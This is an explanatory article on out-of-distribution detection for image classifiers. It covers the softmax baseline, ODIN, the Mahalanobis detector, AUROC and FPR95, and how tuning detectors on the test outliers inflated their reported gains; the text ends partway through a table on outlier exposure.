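# Out-of-distribution detectors tuned to particular dataset pairs, and why their gains did not generalise

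## The task, the datasets and the scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The usual experiment mixes a classifier's own test images with images from another dataset and measures how well a score computed for each image separates the two groups. From 2016 onwards many papers reported large gains in such experiments, often on the same few pairs of datasets, but these gains did not produce a method that works best everywhere. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on common benchmarks and found that their ranking could change a good deal from one dataset to another.

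### Why a classifier needs a detector

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". With ten classes it computes ten numbers, the logits f_1 to f_10, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_10))

The ten probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the picture shows. Because of the exponential, a modest change in one logit can greatly increase the top probability. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the top class gets 45%; if the tenth is 5, it gets 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits, and the top class received 91% on average.

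The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed the issue among five research problems about accidents. It considers a model trained on one distribution of data, p_0, and deployed on another, p*. Ideally, the model would often perform well on p*, and otherwise detect that it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and is often very confident in its mistakes, which some of the team had seen in their own work. A medical classifier may give a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody sends the case for review. A more worrying example is a safety check that depends on a trained model, such as a test of whether a route is clear, because it can fail without any outward sign.

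OOD detection addresses a narrow form of the second of these two requirements. The task is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. This differs from predicting whether the classifier's answer is wrong, because classifiers make mistakes on familiar data and get some unfamiliar data right. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treated error prediction and OOD detection as two problems, although they used the same score for both.

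A detector scores each input and flags it if the score falls below a threshold. Here a high score means that the input resembles the training data, though some papers reverse the sign. The simplest score is the classifier's own top probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MSP can work despite the 91% on noise, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. If real digits score 99%, a threshold of 95% separates them from the noise.

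### Two kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the model's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from another source. Zhang and colleagues noticed that existing papers, including the theoretical ones, lacked a formal definition, and proposed one. A distribution is OOD if, for any fraction below 100%, some region of the input space contains more than that fraction of its data and effectively none of the ID data. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals.

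If outliers meet this definition, a detector that flags everything in that region would in principle be nearly perfect, but its builder does not know where the region is.

Outliers can differ from training data through semantic shift, where they show classes that the training set lacks, or through covariate shift, where style, lighting, sensor or resolution changes how the images look but the relation between image and label stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. For example, a vision system needs a detector of semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle for the first time, and a detector of covariate shift at night, when it recognises familiar objects less reliably.

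Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a night-time photograph of a dog, and the answer partly depends on the application. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe semantic shift as the mainstream target, reasoning that people expect a classifier to cope with a change of style. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject anything that deviates from its training data. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry dog as ID. Their formal definition does not quite support this, since a training set without blurry pictures puts no probability on the region where blurry dogs lie, but in practice the class labels determine what counts as ID.

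### The datasets, and near and far pairs

Eight image collections account for most of the experiments.

- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.
- CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size and style in 100 other classes, among them apples, bottles and mountains.
- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, shows digits on the fronts of buildings, in colour.
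- MNIST shows handwritten digits in greyscale.
- FashionMNIST copies MNIST's format but shows clothes, shoes and bags.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to household objects.
- TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 of ImageNet's classes and smaller pictures.
- LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) shows ten types of scene, such as bedrooms and churches.

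An ID–OOD pair is one training dataset together with one outlier dataset. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a far-OOD pair. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles while SVHN shows house numbers, and the pictures also differ in colour, texture and composition. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD pair. Both show objects and are subsets of a larger collection called Tiny Images, so there is very little covariate shift and a detector has to rely on differences between the classes. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of Zhang's benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as having obvious covariate shift as well.

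Whether a dataset counts as near-OOD or far-OOD depends on the dataset the model was trained on. In the 2022 *OpenOOD* benchmark, FashionMNIST is near-OOD for a model trained on MNIST, because the two have a similar background style, and far-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Some pairs contain no semantic outliers. SVHN and MNIST, for example, both show the ten digits and differ only in appearance. Other pairs overlap in part, and benchmark builders have to clean them by hand. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR.

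Sorting outlier sets into near and far is more awkward for ImageNet. Its 1,000 categories are so varied that no outlier set is obviously closer in meaning than another, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard" by definition, and finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is less informative there than on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the two groups with graded levels of semantic and covariate shift, which seems more accurate, though most papers still report the two groups.

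### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers report two scores, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

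Suppose that five ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five outliers score 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 25 pairs of one ID image and one outlier. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five outliers. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than every outlier except the one at 0.75, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which is an AUROC of 84%.

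Calculating the area under the ROC curve directly gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold falls. The detector accepts two of the five ID images (40%) before the first outlier, four (80%) before the second, and all five before the third. Each outlier takes up a fifth of the horizontal axis, so the area is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84.

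For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only five, that means all of them, so the threshold is just below 0.4. The outliers at 0.75 and 0.5 are then accepted too, giving an FPR95 of 40%. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they call debatable, an AUROC between 80% and 90% is "good", yet this detector accepts two of every five outliers. Much of this is due to one low-scoring ID image, since a threshold just below 0.6 would accept only one outlier. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest few ID scores.

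Some papers report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate instead of FPR95. This rate is 100% minus FPR95. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), for instance, lists 89.6% for its detector in one test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, equivalent to an FPR95 of 10.4%.

Papers also differ, less visibly, in which group they count as positive. The definition above treats ID inputs as the positives, as the 2022 version of *OpenOOD* did. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. In the example, catching all five outliers requires a threshold above 0.75, and three of the five ID images score below that. The same ten scores therefore give an FPR95 of 40% when ID inputs are the positives and 60% when outliers are. AUROC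 is the same either way, because reversing the roles and the signs leaves every pair in the same order.

The ambiguity persists in current work. *RankOOD* (2025), a paper on a training method for detectors, lists an AUROC of 88.03% and an FPR95 of 48.17% for MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. The AUROC is identical to the one in Zhang's benchmark, so the FPR95 probably also follows that benchmark's convention of treating outliers as positives, which would make it not comparable with an FPR95 from 2017.

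### What the numbers mean when outliers are rare

Neither number depends on how common outliers are, but a detector's usefulness does. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported that their detector, ODIN, cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet as the outliers. If a detector with an FPR95 of 4.3% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are outliers, it catches about 96 of the 100 outliers. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, which is 495 false alarms, so about 16% of its roughly 591 alarms are right.

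Reducing FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% raises the number of outliers caught from about 65 to about 96, which is a real gain if missing an outlier has serious consequences. But the share of alarms that are correct rises only from 12% to 16%. Even an FPR95 of zero would leave it at 17%, because the 495 false alarms come from setting the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs, and no detector can change that number without a different threshold. An operator who wanted few false alarms would have to accept perhaps 99.9% of normal inputs, and FPR95 does not measure how many outliers would then be missed.

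If half the inputs were outliers, about 95% of the alarms would be right. Test sets tend to be closer to this even split than to the case where outliers are rare. Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", which averages the rates of false alarms and missed outliers, explicitly assuming that ID inputs and outliers are equally likely. Plain accuracy is no help when outliers are rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99% of the 10,000 inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against accuracy for this reason and added the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of alarms that are right. AUPR depends on the proportion of outliers in the test set, which the experimenter chose.

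### What a test on one pair claims

An AUROC measures how well a detector separates the ID data from one particular source of outliers. Researchers usually want to support the broader claim that the detector will flag any input unlike its training data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that in real applications it may be difficult to know in advance which outliers a system will meet. A test on one dataset pair supports the broader claim only if performance on one outlier set is evidence about performance on others.

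A detector can do well on one dataset pair for reasons peculiar to that pair. For example, a rule that flags any picture with a large digit in the middle would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, but it would be close to useless against CIFAR-100. If a detector instead measures how typical an image is of the training data, the origin of the outliers should matter little, and success on SVHN's house numbers would be a fair sign of success on many other datasets. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN can't distinguish the digit rule from a detector that measures typicality.

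A large test set does not show how well a detector handles other kinds of outliers. Ten thousand SVHN images give a precise score on SVHN, but they represent only one of the places outliers might come from. Testing on more outlier sets helps, though less if the sets are alike. Liang and colleagues tested each network on seven, of which two were random noise and four were cropped or shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN. Scores can also vary a good deal between sets. With one digit classifier and one detector score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 99% against uniform noise and 85% against letters in various typefaces.

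## Detectors tuned on the outliers they were tested on, 2016–2018

The best-known detectors of 2016 to 2018 are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from a trained classifier without changing it. The earliest, the MSP baseline, has no settings. The later ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors achieved much better results, but both have settings, and the researchers chose those settings using samples from the same outlier datasets on which they then reported results. Outlier samples used to choose settings are usually called OOD validation data.

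### The softmax baseline

In symbols, the baseline score is MSP(x) = max_i p_i(x).

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and with a practical way to test it. Earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers often relied on proprietary or low-quality data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used one existing dataset as the source of outliers for another, a method anybody could copy.

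The colour-image tests used a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100. The outliers were random noise and photographs from SUN, a collection covering 397 types of scene. Against SUN, the AUROC was 95% for the CIFAR-10 network and 91% for the CIFAR-100 network. Against Gaussian noise, it was 97% and 88%. Noise was harder to detect than photographs for the CIFAR-100 network, which gave noise images an average top probability of 77% and scenes only 56%.

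The weaker results came from text. A classifier of newsgroup posts, trained on 15 subjects, separated posts on five other subjects with an AUROC of 75%. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, reached 80% when the outliers were tweets and 61% when they were weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. Its top probability on weblog words averaged 93%. Outliers similar to the training data did not always lower MSP's score, since two tests with held-out news subjects gave 92% and 95%. Still, the paper that set up the task already included a case where such outliers brought the score near chance.

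MSP uses no outlier samples, so none of these figures depends on having outliers in advance.

### ODIN: temperature

Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), which kept the softmax probability as the score but added a temperature to the softmax and slightly changed the image before computing it.

The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax. With K classes,

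S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / (exp(f_1(x)/T) + ... + exp(f_K(x)/T))

and the score S(x; T) is the largest of these K values. Setting T = 1 gives MSP. A very large T pushes all the probabilities towards 1/K, so that scores differ only in the later decimal places, but detection depends only on their order.

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. It gives an outlier 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At temperature T = 1, the dog's maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 88%, because "cat" takes most of the remainder, and the outlier's is 94%, so MSP wrongly ranks the outlier above the dog. At T = 1000, the dog scores 10.08% and the outlier 10.05%, which puts them in the right order.

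Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a Taylor expansion, which replaces a function by the first few terms of a series. Let Δ_i be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential gives

S(x; T) = 1 / (sum over all i of exp(−Δ_i/T))

When T is large, exp(−Δ_i/T) is close to 1 − Δ_i/T + Δ_i²/(2T²). Substituting this gives

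S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (K−1)·U_1/T + (K−1)·U_2/(2T²))

where U_1 is the average gap over the other K − 1 classes and U_2 is the average squared gap. The score therefore rises with U_1 − U_2/(2T).

They then measured both quantities for a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The ID images had larger average gaps U_1, which helps detection. But among images with the same U_1, the ID images also tended to have larger U_2, which lowers their scores. This seems to be because real classes resemble each other unevenly. A dog image's "cat" logit is close to its "dog" logit and its "truck" logit is far below, whereas the logits below an outlier's top one tend to be close to each other. Raising T shrinks the U_2 term, so the score depends mainly on U_1.

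In the worked example, U_1 is 9.1 for the dog and 5 for the outlier, and U_2 is 89.3 for the dog and 25 for the outlier. At T = 1000, U_1 − U_2/(2T) is about 9.07 for the dog and 4.99 for the outlier. The expansion is inaccurate at T = 1 because the gaps are too large compared with T, so it explains the effect of a high temperature better than it explains exactly how MSP goes wrong.

Liang and colleagues also proved that, when the image is left unchanged, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows, and that this constant depends on the classifier only through U_1, the gap between the top logit and the average of the others. In their measurements the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100, so temperature scaling at T = 1000 amounts in practice to ranking images by U_1.

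### ODIN: changing the image

Before computing the final score, ODIN alters the image slightly:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S(x; T))

Each entry of the gradient ∇_x log S is the rate at which the log of the score changes as one pixel value rises. ODIN raises the score by moving every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a classifier err, use the same kind of step in the opposite direction.

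Each pixel value adds about ε times the absolute size of its gradient entry to the log score. Over the whole image,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇_x log S(x; T)‖_1

where ‖·‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values. Images with larger gradients gain more. CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient sums than most of the outlier images, even among images that started with the same score, so the step pulls apart images that temperature alone would leave level. If ε is too large, terms that the approximation leaves out begin to matter and detection gets worse.

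The algebra here shows how U_1 and the gradient sum enter the score. ID images had the larger values with the particular networks and outlier sets tested, but the derivation gives no reason to expect the same pattern with a new kind of outlier.

### How Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN

For each outlier set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and used them to choose a temperature and a value of ε. They tried ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) with 21 values of ε, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.004. They kept whichever of the 210 combinations had the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images, and reported results on the remaining images. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), whose successor method *Generalized ODIN* uses no outlier samples, point out that this procedure yields a separate value of ε for each outlier set.

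ODIN was tuned and tested on separate images, so its results are not inflated by memorising test images, and its two settings leave little room for that anyway. However, the tuning relies on knowing where the outliers come from. To follow the procedure, an operator would need about 1,000 examples of the outliers the system was going to meet. Liang and colleagues argue against retraining a classifier on outliers because there are too many possible outliers to cover, and much the same objection applies to tuning on them.

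The drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% came from the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as the outliers. AUROC on the same pair rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. On LSUN scenes shrunk to CIFAR's size, FPR95 fell from 33.6% to 3.8%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 67.8% to 17.3% on cropped TinyImageNet images and from 82.2% to 44.3% on shrunken ones.

These figures also depended on the network. With a Wide ResNet, another standard design, results on CIFAR-10 against cropped TinyImageNet improved only from 38.9% to 23.4%, and AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

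### The Mahalanobis detector

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Kimin Lee and three colleagues set aside the class probabilities and measured how far an image lies from the training data inside the network. A classifier converts an image, layer by layer, into lists of numbers called features. The last list before the logits is f(x). For each class c, they averaged the features of its n_c training images:

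μ_c = (1/n_c) · sum of f(x_i) over training images of class c

They then estimated one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together around their class means. With n training images in total,

Σ = (1/n) · sum over c, and over images of class c, of (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

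M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

This distance measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If the training features have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first case and 25 in the second.

The justification came from a known result in statistics. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. Lee's team inferred that features trained for a softmax classifier might be distributed this way. But the converse does not hold, because other distributions also give softmax probabilities.

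Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the shared covariance implausible and looked for another reason why the score works. They ranked the 512 directions in the feature space of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by how much the training data vary along each. A classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. For detecting SVHN, however, the other 503 directions gave an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the top nine and 93.9% for the full distance. A version that ignores the classes and uses a single mean for the whole training set also reached 93.9%.

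The Mahalanobis score seems to work mainly by detecting unusual values in directions that the classifier hardly uses. ODIN instead depends on the classifier's confidence, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that adding ODIN's score to the Mahalanobis score usually improved detection.

The full detector has two more parts. One is a perturbation like ODIN's, which moves the pixels so as to raise M(x):

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇_x M(x))

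The other part combines scores from several layers. Lee's team computed a separate score M_ℓ at the end of each block of layers ℓ, with its own means and covariance, and summed α_ℓ · M_ℓ(x) over the blocks to get the final score. A logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, learned the weights α_ℓ from examples labelled as ID or outlier.

For each ID–OOD pair, the tuning set contained 1,000 images from each dataset. These images determined the layer weights and the choice of ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. ODIN uses its outlier samples only to choose settings from a grid, while this method also uses them to train a small classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Kamoi and Kobayashi reused the original code's data split, taking these samples from the datasets' test images and evaluating on the rest.

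An experiment on a ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers, measured how much these additions contributed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP caught 32.5% of the SVHN images and tuned ODIN caught 86.6%. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which needs no outliers, caught 54.5%. Adding the tuned perturbation raised this to 92.3%, adding the tuned layer weights instead raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.4%.

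With both additions, it caught more outliers than ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training set and outlier set in the main comparison. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with LSUN as the outliers, it caught 90.9% of them, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

### Tuning on different outliers

Lee's team objected to ODIN's tuning because the outliers often can't be known beforehand. Their own main results used the same kind of tuning, but they also repeated every experiment, tuning on adversarial images instead of the test outliers. They made these images from ID images with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient that increases the classifier's error.

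The ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had the worst results. The table gives the share of outliers caught when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Test outliers | MSP, no tuning | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
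| TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

On SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector lost 50 points. ODIN did worse than MSP, the untuned baseline, even though its search grid included T = 1 and ε = 0, which reproduce MSP exactly. Tuning on adversarial images had therefore selected worse settings than these.

Lee's team wrote that the Mahalanobis detector could do without outlier samples "while maintaining its performance". This held in 13 of the 18 combinations, where the share of outliers caught fell by less than five percentage points or rose. In the other five, it fell by 20 points or more. They also wrote that their detector, tuned on adversarial images, beat ODIN tuned on real outliers. It did so in most combinations, but not in three that tested a CIFAR classifier on SVHN.

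Adversarial images may be a poor substitute for the test outliers. They are CIFAR photographs with small alterations and look nothing like house numbers, so a different set of real images might work better. Liang and colleagues tested tuning on a different set of real images in Appendix H of the ODIN paper, and they use that test to support their claim that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant".

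Liang, Li and Srikant tuned ODIN on each of their seven outlier sets in turn and measured FPR95 on all seven, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results. Tuning on the other, cropped LSUN, raised FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% of the MSP baseline. The Wide ResNet was a little more sensitive to the choice of tuning set. Its FPR95 on cropped LSUN was 21.8% when ODIN was tuned on that set and 31.3% when it was tuned on resized TinyImageNet, against 35.0% for MSP. ODIN outperformed MSP in every combination.

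The statement is accurate for those experiments, but they cover few settings. Apart from the noise, the outliers are all crops or scaled-down copies of ordinary photographs, and three of those five sets show scenes. The experiments include neither SVHN nor networks trained on CIFAR-100. The settings Liang and colleagues list for their other networks suggest that a single setting is less likely to suit every outlier set when the network is trained on CIFAR-100. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the search gave T = 1000 for all seven outlier sets. For the one trained on CIFAR-100, it gave T = 1000 for the photographs and T = 1 for both kinds of noise.

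Kamoi and Kobayashi later ran the missing test. They tuned both detectors on SVHN and then measured AUROC on TinyImageNet and LSUN. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

- the Mahalanobis detector fell from 98.2% to 58.4% on TinyImageNet and from 98.2% to 43.4% on LSUN, compared with tuning on each test set itself;
- ODIN fell from 87.6% to 57.0% on TinyImageNet and from 85.6% to 51.7% on LSUN.

An AUROC of 43.4% is worse than guessing. In experiments by Lee's team with the same type of network, untuned MSP scored 77.2% on TinyImageNet and 75.8% on LSUN, so an operator would have done better with this baseline than with either detector tuned on SVHN. The losses were smaller with CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis detector lost only 2.5 points on TinyImageNet with DenseNet but almost 12 with ResNet.

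Tuning in the reverse direction transferred much better. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the Mahalanobis detector on TinyImageNet, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 97.9% on LSUN, the same as after tuning on LSUN itself, and 91.6% on SVHN, compared with 97.1% after tuning on SVHN. TinyImageNet and LSUN both consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and a detector may partly be picking up traces of the shrinking. That would help explain why settings transfer so well between them, and why Liang and colleagues found so little difference among their sets.

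The same four researchers had met a stronger form of the problem a year earlier, in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee et al., 2017). They used outliers in training, adding a penalty that pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes on these inputs. With SVHN as the training outliers, the share of SVHN images that a CIFAR-10 classifier caught rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. But the share caught fell from 13.6% to 9.9% on TinyImageNet and from 14.0% to 10.5% on LSUN, neither of which was used in training. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as its outliers, by contrast, caught all the images from both unseen datasets.

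Together, the experiments support a narrower version of the ODIN paper's claim. Settings carry over well when the tuning outliers resemble the test outliers, or when the ID data are easy to tell from any ordinary photograph, as house numbers are. Otherwise they can carry over very badly, and an operator who doesn't know what outliers to expect cannot tell which case applies.

The size of ODIN's failure is uncertain because the studies searched different ranges of the perturbation size ε. Liang and colleagues never let ε exceed 0.004, while Lee's team and Kamoi and Kobayashi allowed values up to 0.2, fifty times as large. With a wide range, tuning on an unrepresentative set can select a perturbation that seriously harms detection on other datasets, so some of ODIN's losses might shrink with the original range. The Mahalanobis detector has the further problem that its layer weights can be fitted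 to one outlier set.

### New classes from the same collection

The ODIN paper also reports a result that better tuning would not have improved. Liang and colleagues randomly split the classes of CIFAR-100, trained networks on 80 of them and used the other 20 as outliers. Images in both groups come from the same collection and share the same size and style, so only the classes differ.

ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1% and raised its AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%. The FPR95 of two Wide ResNets fell by similar amounts, from 80.4% to 78.3% and from 82.4% to 78.4%. Yet on cropped TinyImageNet, ODIN cut the same DenseNet's FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%.

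A mismatch between tuning and test outliers cannot be the cause, because the paper lists settings chosen for the 20 held-out classes. For the DenseNet these were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, the smallest nonzero value on the grid. These settings turn both of ODIN's additions almost off, so even tuning on samples from the same held-out classes gave nothing much better than MSP.

The Taylor expansion helps explain this. Liang and colleagues compared the DenseNet's outputs for an apple, one of the 80 training classes, with its outputs for a red pepper, which was not in the training classes. The two sets of logits were similar, and in both the second and third largest were close to the largest. If an outlier has the same gaps between its logits as a training image, it also has the same U_1 and U_2, so no temperature can separate the two.

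They also measured the distance between the datasets with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is near zero when two sets of images have similar distributions. The distance from the 80 classes was 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet, 0.095 for the shrunken version and 0.057 for the 20 held-out classes. ODIN's FPR95 on the three was 22.7%, 46.3% and 81.1%, respectively.

The ODIN paper's appendix contains two more pairs of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, ODIN reduced the DenseNet's FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%, but AUROC rose only from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. The Mahalanobis detector's main results include no such pair, since the outliers for its CIFAR networks came from SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN.

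## Attempts to do without the test outliers

An operator usually has no sample of the outliers a detector will meet, so between 2018 and 2020 three groups of researchers tried to do without one. One changed the test, another trained classifiers on a very broad collection of outliers, and the third tuned a detector on ID data alone. Theorists later studied when a method that uses no outliers can come with any guarantee.

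### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, objected to experiments that use only two datasets, since a method can score well by learning what separates that particular pair. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three:

1. Train a model on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings so that they best separate held-out source images from a second dataset, such as MNIST.
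3. Keep those settings and measure accuracy on fresh source images mixed half and half with a third dataset, such as FashionMNIST.

Shafaei's team ran this test on all 308 compatible combinations of seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise. With 34 variants of about a dozen methods, the total was 10,472 runs. The methods included the MSP baseline, ODIN, distances to the nearest training images, and autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild their training images and tend to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The underlying classifiers were two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For comparison, the team also ran 22 of the variants on 46 ordinary pairs.

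The crudest method, a network trained to tell the source dataset from the second dataset, was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets. On a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the second dataset, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

Simple methods did well on small images. Nearest-neighbour distances between raw pixels matched or beat everything else on the greyscale datasets, and beat MSP on average over all the combinations. But the simple methods' accuracy fell towards chance on larger photographs. ODIN did best there, though Shafaei and colleagues put the average accuracy of all the methods at only 60% to 78%. They did not test the Mahalanobis detector.

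OD-test accuracies aren't comparable with AUROC, because they also depend on whether a threshold tuned on one outlier dataset works on another. Suppose ID images score between 0.6 and 1 and random noise scores below 0.1. Tuning on the noise might set the threshold at 0.3. If the third dataset's images all score 0.5, the detector accepts every one of them, so its accuracy is 50%, even though its AUROC is 100%. An operator has to choose a threshold, so this seems fair to measure, but a low OD-test accuracy doesn't show whether the problem is the score or the threshold.

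### Outlier exposure

Shafaei's team advised practitioners to tune on the widest variety of outliers they could find. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich went further in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and trained the classifier itself on a large, varied outlier set that did not include the test outliers. For a classifier with K classes, whose probability for class i is p_i(x), the training loss is

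average over ID images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over auxiliary outliers of [−(1/K) · sum over i of log p_i(x')]

where y is the correct class. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes its minimum is 2.30, and an outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others costs 4.15. After training, the detector score is still MSP.

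Lee's team had used the same kind of penalty in 2017, with SVHN as the training outliers, but it did not transfer to photographs. Outlier exposure mainly changed where the outliers came from. For classifiers of CIFAR and SVHN, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. For classifiers of TinyImageNet and of Places365, a dataset of scenes, they came from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories.

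To keep the test outliers out of training, Hendrycks's team removed every CIFAR picture from Tiny Images and every picture in the usual 1,000-category ImageNet from the larger ImageNet collection. They also chose λ (0.5 for images) using artificial outliers, such as noise, blends of two training images, and training images cut into 16 squares and shuffled. They used the same λ for all the test sets.

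For CIFAR-10 the average AUROC over the test outliers rose from 89.3% with plain MSP to 97.8%. For CIFAR-100 it rose from 73.1% to 87.9%, and for Places365 from 66.5% to 90.6%. The cost in accuracy was small, since the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate went from 5.16% to 5.27%. The gains on individual pairs were much less even:

| Training set | Test outliers | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MSP after outlier exposure |
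|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
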